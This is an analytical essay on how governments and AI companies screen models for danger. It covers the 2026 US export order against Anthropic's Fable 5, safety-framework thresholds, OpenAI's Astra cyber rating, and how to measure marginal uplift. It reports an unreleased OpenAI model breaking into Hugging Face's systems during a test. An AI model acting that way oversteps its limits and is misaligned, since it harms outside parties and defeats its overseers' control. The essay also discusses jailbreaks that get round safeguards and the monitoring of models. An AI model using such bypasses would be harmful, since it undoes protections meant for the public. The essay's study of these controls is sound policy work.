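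The new rule still uses compute as a criterion, but it measures the computing power that a data centre supplies to certain customers. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (about 760 Nvidia H100 chips) to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies with a parent in one of those places.

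This test combines a number with facts about the customer, and an outsider can check much of both. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. An exporter therefore has to consider how much computing power the customer gets, who the customer is and what the system is for. These details can distinguish a shop from a company that trains frontier models, although a customer could hide its ownership or split its orders between unconnected data centres.

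### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Fable 5 had safeguards to block cybersecurity tasks. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

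Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about both models. The letter required the company to get a licence to supply them to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the military-intelligence rule and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

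The US government's letter ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening. The shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that such a control might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

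A second letter followed on 26 June. Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign staff and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

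Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

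### From a few users to everyone

The military-intelligence rule concerns a small set of users, but the government extended the restriction to all foreign persons. Anthropic then extended it to everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

Each step had a reason. A ban on users in Russia and China alone would miss a GRU officer who used a front company or a helper in a friendly country. Anthropic faced prosecution if it let a single foreign user through.

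But each step made the restriction less selective. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's legitimate users are foreign, and so is everyone who works for a hostile intelligence agency. A screen for foreign nationality would then flag all of the dangerous users and 60% of the safe ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Turning the model off for everyone has a ratio of 1, because it blocks all of both groups.

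That can still be the right decision in an emergency, if one dangerous user could do enough harm. But if other public models could do the same work, an intelligence agency would lose little when Fable 5 became unavailable.

The late-June exemption listed approved users, so officials no longer needed Anthropic to recognise hostile ones. This probably explains why the model with fewer restrictions on hacking came back first. Officials could list the organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but not every member of the public who might use Fable 5. When the controls ended, none of the three reported undertakings concerned nationality. The government was relying on Anthropic to find and report misuse.

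### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

The government's case began when a company it trusted, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort.

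Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from an executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, carries out such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen the technique reveal a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Outside testers, government bodies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

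Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, including a planned stock-market listing, and officials may have had evidence they could not share. The letter gave no details that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts. But the dispute does show that it would have been informative to ask, "Does the jailbreak give an attacker help that other available models do not?" The answer could differ from model to model, and the two sides in effect disagreed about it. If Anthropic is right that no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks, the answer to "Can someone get round the safeguards?" is yes for every current model, so asking it would not help tell them apart.

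Four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including downloadable ones, have the same or a similar capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence and what Anthropic would have to do to have the control lifted.

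### Whether the law allowed it

Lawyers disagreed about whether BIS can control an AI model, whether using one counts as an export, and whether a rule about military intelligence can support a ban on all foreigners.

The regulations cover technology, which they define as information needed to develop, produce or use another product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and notes that the letter did not specify which product the models were needed for.

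Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. If a model's output contains information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool, that output could be controlled technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter restricted the models and never mentioned particular outputs. Most of those outputs also did not exist yet, so a ban on access would cover only potential releases.

Fable 5 users send text and get text back, while the weights and source code stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS did not already have that power.

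The government could answer that access to a model reveals more than access to ordinary software. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories use it. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. BIS's November rule on remote access avoids this problem because its licence requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods.

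Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, but thinks a blanket ban would require proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disputed whether they were.

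The 2018 law was less tied to particular countries, but this was apparently the first time Commerce had used its emerging-technology power. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the law's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers.

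Harvard Law Review also concludes that Commerce probably could not have used the control list instead, because BIS had rescinded the entry for model weights in May 2025. But GAO's finding implies that the entry was still in force in June 2026, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. The entry would not have helped much anyway, since it covered the transfer of weights and Fable 5's users never received them.

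Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could be more precise next time by using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS wants to control while it decides how to classify them. BIS could use the category to publish the technical features that worry the government, and developers could then check their own models before release. The question "What is it?" would once again have different answers for different models. The entry would have to be based on marginal uplift, or it would soon flag every new model on the market.

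## What AI companies ask before they release a model

Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic three days after Fable 5 came out, but AI companies apply their own screens before release. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes dangerous abilities a model might have and what the company will do if a model has them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar.

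Each company's framework contains a short set of screening questions. One is whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. A yes flags the model. OpenAI has two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, generally needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, also needs them during development.

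OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, then reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as red-teaming by experts. The committee does not have to follow the scores, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and senior management can reject the committee's advice. Most of the people who test the model, judge the results and want to sell it therefore work for the same company, and vague wording in a threshold lets them reach the answer they would prefer.

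### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The upper one concerns new weapons, and covers models that a well-resourced team could use to complete a weapons project that would otherwise require a rare expert.

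The table divides the upper threshold into its parts. The last column is an estimate.

| Part | What the policy says | Could a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A "well-resourced team", for example with support from recent PhDs from top programmes | Yes, testers can recruit similar people |
| Resources | For example, millions of dollars | Yes, testers can set a budget |
| Outcome | The whole project, from design to use, for a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 | No, experts have to judge from harmless parts of the task |
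| Scarce input replaced | One of a small number of "world-leading specialists", for example hundreds | Partly, by comparing the model's help with a specialist's |
| Dated comparison | What the team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023, for example | Partly, while testers can still run those models |

This is a far better question than "Could the model help someone develop a biological weapon?", since the answer to that is yes for any chatbot that can explain biology. A homework tutor that explains how viruses copy themselves does not reach Anthropic's threshold, because the team could learn the same thing from a textbook and would still have to recruit the specialist.

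A review question improves most when it names the specialist a model is compared with. A threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but two readers could disagree about what "substantially" means. The current wording replaces that word with a comparison to an expert. Testers could give one team a model and another team an expert, set both a harmless task about as difficult as the weapons work, and see whether the first team does as well.

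However, nobody can responsibly test the outcome. A team might do well at every harmless exercise and still fail at the real project, or the exercises might leave out a step that the model makes much easier. Experts have to judge how far the results apply to a real project, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that they will not all agree. The threshold is also mainly about biology, since few chemical weapons could plausibly do as much damage as COVID-19.

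The policy gives the budget, the "hundreds" of specialists and the year 2023 as examples, so they aren't firm limits. If 3,000 people had the necessary expertise, one careful reader might say it was no longer scarce, while another might say it was still scarce because the team couldn't hire any of them. Anthropic could remove this doubt by making the examples part of the definition.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

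A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things against hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have worked to protect them. The first is to find and use "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, in many such systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish.

| Phrase | Could a test settle it? |
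|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Yes, the attack works or it doesn't, and the maker can say whether it knew of the flaw |
| "of all severity levels" | Mostly, because the security industry already scores flaws for severity |
| "many" | No, the framework gives no number |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Partly, since "hardened" and "critical" are matters of degree |
| "without human intervention" | Yes, once someone decides what counts as intervening |
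| "end-to-end" | Yes |
| "novel strategies" | No, experts have to judge |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Yes, by reading the instructions that the model received |

More of the phrases in OpenAI's threshold are testable than in Anthropic's. This is partly because the threshold covers computer security, where testers can attack a copy of a real system without hurting anyone. It also does not refer to a budget or a dated comparison. The model has to do the work by itself, so testers do not need a control group of people working without it.

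The drawback of that simplicity is that the threshold measures only what a model can do, which is just part of marginal uplift. It also leaves out cost. A model that needed $10 million of computing time for each successful attack would count the same as one that needed $100, though far fewer criminals could afford the first. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include cost. One way the company's models could reach it is by being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what those employees cost.

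### Showing an ability and ruling it out

For the same threshold, a company can ask either "Have we shown that the model has this ability?" or "Can we rule it out?" A company that asks the first question flags a model only when a test demonstrates the ability, while one that asks the second flags every model unless there is good evidence that the ability is missing.

Suppose 100 models go through testing, and 10 of them really have the ability.

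| Test result | Models with the ability (10) | Models without it (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the ability | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 3 | 29 |
| Seems to rule it out | 1 | 60 |

If the company flags only the models that showed the ability, it catches 6 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags one safe model, perhaps because that model had memorised the answers. The likelihood ratio is 54. If the company flags every model for which it can't rule out the ability, it catches 9 but wrongly flags 30, and the ratio falls to 2.7. This stricter rule avoids three misses but adds 29 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss does more harm than about ten needless rounds of safeguards.

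Needless safeguards usually do more harm than a needless review, because they affect customers. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra, the model it released in September 2026, would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. A company can limit this harm by taking minor, reversible steps when it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, and saving more disruptive steps for when it has shown that the model has it.

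The two questions also give companies different incentives to test well. A company can get a reassuring answer by testing badly if the question is whether tests have shown a dangerous ability. If the tests must instead rule the ability out, a weak test should leave the answer unclear and the model flagged. The second question only works if someone checks the tests, since a careless company could report a weak test as conclusive.

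Weak tests can underestimate what a model can do. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several tries. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these omissions had hidden much. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, and it tests versions that rarely refuse so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for inability.

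Anthropic moved towards ruling out dangerous capabilities in October 2024, when it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By February 2026, it was struggling to make that case for one threshold on automating AI research. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said ruling this out relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like".

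Anthropic responded by relying less on those judgments. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The question "Is this model clearly better than Opus 4.5?" is much easier to answer, and a wrong "no" to the harder question now does less damage.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI used both questions on Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal testing and expert advice, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber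 capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading company had committed to slowing its own model because of the model's hacking abilities.

On 18 August, OpenAI was still saying that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company had determined that the model presented a Critical risk. Readers could have mistaken OpenAI's precaution for a finding that the model had met the threshold.

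OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. That score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI suspected that material from the test had leaked into the model's training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

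This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software. It is less clear that a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to use judgment to conclude that they do. OpenAI also wrote "without human intervention" in the framework, but wrote in its announcement that Astra can work without a person guiding each step, which is slightly different. An expert who chooses the target and sets up the tools has intervened, even if she then leaves the model alone.

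Outside tests mostly support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of easy challenges on real systems, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. That failure could count against the rating if the Critical threshold requires success against the best-protected systems, but the other results could support it if success against many protected systems is enough.

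Irregular's tests differed from OpenAI's but also showed a large gap between Sol and Astra, which makes it more likely that the threshold marks a real difference between the two models. On one of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra.

Attacks on simulated networks are weaker evidence of what a model could do to a well-defended real network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that the simulated networks it uses to test models lack active defenders and other protections that such a network would have.

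OpenAI had some commercial reasons to prefer a lower rating, since a Critical rating brings delays, but it also had an incentive to prefer a higher one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to companies that want to defend their networks as a crucial source of revenue, and a Critical rating shows those customers that the model is very good at finding flaws. The outside tests are useful partly because they make it less important to guess which incentive was stronger.

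OpenAI put its first precautions in place more than three weeks before it was confident in the rating. If it had waited for a demonstration, work on Astra could have continued under the weaker rules until September. This case shows that asking the more cautious question can lead to earlier precautions, but one correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are right.

OpenAI had not fully settled what to do after a model was flagged. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it seems to have developed Astra first. It stopped some training, held back its largest run until 28 August and continued smaller work under stricter controls. It then declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released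 the model on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's posts describe the safeguards in some detail but do not set out a Critical standard that an outsider could compare them with.

### When every new model crosses the threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High, and by September Astra had reached Critical. The answer to "Is the model at least High?" is therefore yes for both Sol and Astra, and only "Is it Critical?" distinguishes them. If OpenAI's next models are Critical too, the answer to both questions will be yes for all of them.

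A threshold that every new model crosses can still be a good rule, because it ensures that the company applies its safeguards each time. But it no longer helps a reviewer decide which new model deserves the most attention.

A committee that reviews projects built on those models has the same problem, because the hospital's summariser, the homework tutor and the network-intrusion tool might all start from the same Critical model.

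Companies can add a higher threshold or record a score instead of a yes or no. Irregular's percentages still separate models that both succeed at some hard challenges, and no model has solved its Elite challenges, so the next model can still score higher. But a score can't separate models that reach the maximum, and OpenAI's public test has already had a perfect result.

Once dangerous ability is common, differences in safeguards matter more. Astra's dangerous ability was more worrying than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra was safer in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking. OpenAI reported that it refused 91.5% of requests in those tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

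A refusal rate alone does not show whether the safeguards are good enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts and blocks some answers after the model has written them, so the true figure could be much lower. A determined attacker might also find a method that works nearly every time. Reviewers need to know how well all the safeguards together work against someone who keeps trying, and what failure rate the company would have considered too high, which OpenAI's announcement does not state.

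The committee could still single out the intrusion tool by asking whether each project defeats an existing safeguard, even if all three started from the same model.

### Argued reports in place of fixed levels

Anthropic used to rely on AI Safety Levels, each with a list of controls that the company had to have in place once a model reached the matching threshold. In February 2026 it largely dropped these levels for future models but kept the thresholds, so it still asks whether a model has reached one. If a model has, the policy now calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, but mostly doesn't specify which controls the company will use to support that argument.

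Anthropic gives several reasons. It found lists of controls "overly rigid" for abilities that no model yet had. It also says it cannot say in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its best tests change often, and tests fixed early may miss a new danger or raise an alarm when a model is still far below the level of real concern. Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the whole industry regardless of what competitors do.

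The arguments go into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic has to describe how people or models might cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The report resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A list of controls can show that a company installed a filter, but to make a good argument the company also has to explain why the filter would stop the people most likely to attack it.

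Critics can reply that a company can call a weak argument strong, whereas if it misses a fixed threshold, it has to admit that or rewrite the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from April 2025, made a related complaint. The framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so the post concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

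For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision. Some rules make it harder for them to accept a poor argument. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the public version must disclose where Anthropic removed material. But outside review is compulsory only if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review. A report on a model that had crossed only the biological threshold could therefore appear without one.

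Companies can rewrite their thresholds, so thresholds are less rigid than this criticism implies. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had three wordings between February and July 2026. The first referred to fitting two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The second clarified that this meant the overall progress of AI. The third covered the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress level. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions look like honest attempts to fix a hard definition, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish them from attempts to change a threshold because a model was about to cross it.

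The criticism is more convincing about what happens after a flag. If ten reports in a row conclude that the company may proceed, readers learn almost nothing from that conclusion, since a report on a dangerous model would probably have reached it too, and they have to look at the evidence inside. A report would be more informative if the company stated in advance which test result would change its decision, because someone could then check whether that result occurred. This would keep the flexibility of an argument and add some of the firmness of a threshold.

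### Reviewing a model before it is finished

A model that can run programs and reach other computers may cause harm outside the company during training or testing, and a thief may steal it at any stage, so a check made only at release may come too late. When models only produced text for the researchers who tested them, it was reasonable to assume that an unreleased model could not hurt anyone outside the company.

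By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it was then using for released products would have prevented the break-in. A pre-release review would have asked about those safeguards, but only after the break-in had happened.

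OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous. This was also a form of screening, and it missed a dangerous case. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. The new rule will cover many harmless runs, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what a particular model will try to do.

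Saving the strictest rules for models that have reached a Critical threshold can also make those rules take effect too late. A company learns that a model is Critical by testing it, so if it tests only finished models, the protections for development will begin when development is over. OpenAI's framework allows earlier tests when forecasts suggest a severe risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment among the things that company policies cover.

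Anthropic's timetable has a smaller gap. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. The model may already be in use during those 30 days and while Anthropic is making the determination.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was starting to apply this internally. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the proposal, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague would look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent. The senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run.

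A screen catches more dangerous runs if any one reviewer can veto a run. Suppose three reviewers would each object to half of all dangerous runs and a tenth of safe ones. If they judged independently, at least one would object to 88% of the dangerous runs and 27% of the safe ones. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss some of the same dangers. The written dissent may help more, because it can give all three a reason for doubt that the training team left out.

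OpenAI's framework can also apply again after release, when the company lets customers retrain a model or publishes its weights, because either change can make the earlier assessment of its safeguards outdated. The network-intrusion group plans to retrain a model and publish its weights, and that model may have passed its original review when it still refused harmful requests.

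## Measuring marginal uplift and choosing the baseline

Suppose the network-intrusion group finishes retraining its model, and the model can break into a small company's network. How much harm the group would do by publishing it depends on what attackers can already do. Marginal uplift puts a number on the change:

uplift = chance that an actor succeeds with the system − chance that the same actor succeeds without it

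Nobody can calculate marginal uplift without first deciding who the actor is, what counts as success, and what the actor could use instead of the system (the baseline). A bored teenager and a military hacking unit would get very different uplift from the same model. The teenager's uplift would also depend on whether success means finding a flaw or shutting down a hospital's computers for a day. The baseline is the hardest of the three to set because freely available tools keep improving.

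### Differences and ratios

Some researchers divide the two chances instead of subtracting them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across very different tasks. But a ratio and a difference can rank the same two projects in opposite orders.

| | Chance without the system | Chance with it | Difference | Ratio |
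|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X, used by beginners | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 |
| Project Y, used by trained hackers | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |

X looks worse by the ratio and Y by the difference. Which one does more harm depends on how many people try. If 10,000 beginners and 50 hackers each made one attempt, X would add 90 successful attacks and Y would add 5. If only 100 beginners tried, X would add about one. A form should therefore record both chances, so that a reviewer can calculate either measure, and roughly how many people could make the attempt.

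The ratio also fails when nobody succeeds without the system, because its denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true chance of success without the system is zero, but a small trial can easily record no successes by luck. Suppose the true chance is 5% with or without the system, and a trial has ten people in each group. There is a 24% chance that nobody succeeds without the system and at least one person succeeds with it, which would give a useless system an infinite ratio.

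### Where the comparison came from

The current debate over baselines in AI goes back largely to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. At the time, policymakers were arguing about whether developers should let anyone download a model's weights. Critics had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, and that the useful question was how much risk the models added to existing technology, to closed models or to some other reference point. They called this marginal risk and set out six steps for assessing it:

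1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left some of this out. An incomplete study could still be right about the danger but did not show on its own that open models had increased it.

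Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it includes defences. A model might let a fraudster write twice as many convincing emails and still cause little extra harm, if spam filters catch the emails whether a person or the model wrote them. Uplift is easier to test, but a reviewer who sees a large uplift should still ask which defences the attacker would have to get past.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because non-experts can use the models to make such images and the models can run on a phone. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they made that second judgment in February 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI's Astra turned unknown flaws in a hardened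 browser into working attacks. Astra's weights are private, but a reviewer would still have to test today's open models before judging the added risk to be low again.

### One release, four baselines

Suppose a beginner with a newly released model has a 17.5% chance of breaking into a hospital's network within a month. The uplift from the release is different when measured against each of four common baselines.

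| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Uplift of the new release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 4% | 13.5 points |
| The best AI of a fixed date, such as the end of 2023 | 5% | 12.5 points |
| The company's previous model | 12.5% | 5 points |
| The best model now available | 15% | 2.5 points |

A **no-AI baseline** shows how much AI as a whole has raised the danger. It is hard to test because people now use AI without thinking about it. In one laboratory trial in 2025, the organisers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in that group still reported using them occasionally.

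The baseline can be set at a fixed date, as in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which gives the AI models of 2023 as an example. The comparison then stays the same from year to year, as long as testers can still run the old models. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire the models they host, so a downloadable model is a safer reference.

A company can compare a new model with its previous one to check whether its last safety assessment still applies. Outsiders learn very little from this comparison, because the previous model may have been far behind the competition or already dangerous.

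**The best model now available** is the baseline that comes closest to showing what the release itself changes. But "available" needs a definition, because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the network-intrusion group posted a model exactly as capable as the best hosted one, its uplift over this baseline would be zero, yet the group would have made that level of ability permanently available without the company's monitoring. Reviewers should therefore compare a downloadable release with other downloadable models.

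An applicant who wants quick approval has a reason to pick the strongest baseline, because it makes the uplift look smallest. So the form should specify the baseline. AI companies often don't specify one. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already released. They warn that moving towards comparisons with released models could make each new model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

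### How small steps add up

The release in the table could be the fifth in a series. Suppose the industry follows a rule that allows any release adding at most 3 percentage points over the best available model. The series starts from the fixed baseline of 5%, and each release adds 2.5 points.

| Release | Chance of success | Added over the best available model | Added over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
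| First | 7.5% | 2.5 points (passes) | 2.5 points (passes) |
| Second | 10% | 2.5 points (passes) | 5 points (fails) |
| Third | 12.5% | 2.5 points (passes) | 7.5 points (fails) |
| Fourth | 15% | 2.5 points (passes) | 10 points (fails) |
| Fifth | 17.5% | 2.5 points (passes) | 12.5 points (fails) |

All five releases pass, although together they make a successful attack three and a half times as likely. This could happen in good faith if five companies each made one release. A company could also evade the limit deliberately by splitting a 10-point improvement into four releases. With a fixed baseline, the second of the five releases would fail the same 3-point limit.

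Small steps are also hard to measure. A trial would need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 15% to 17.5% at the usual level of statistical significance, but only about 97 in each group to detect the whole rise from 5% to 17.5%. A company that ran a trial of ordinary size before each release would probably find no significant difference five times in a row.

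A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Once a model with a 17.5% success rate is free to download, every later model that matches it will fail the fixed test, even if it adds no uplift over what is already available. The test would give the same answer for every capable model, as happens with a company threshold that each new model crosses. A comparison with currently available models still separates the projects, so a screen needs both baselines.

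### Competitors' models as the baseline

Several AI companies include the current comparison in their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the London research centre GovAI, reviews these frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

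Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used marginal uplift to judge how dangerous their own models were. Microsoft measured uplift over available tools, including downloadable models. Amazon measured it over public research and existing tools, which might include other models. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that wording would let two companies release equally dangerous models, because neither model would be necessary for the catastrophe while the other exists.

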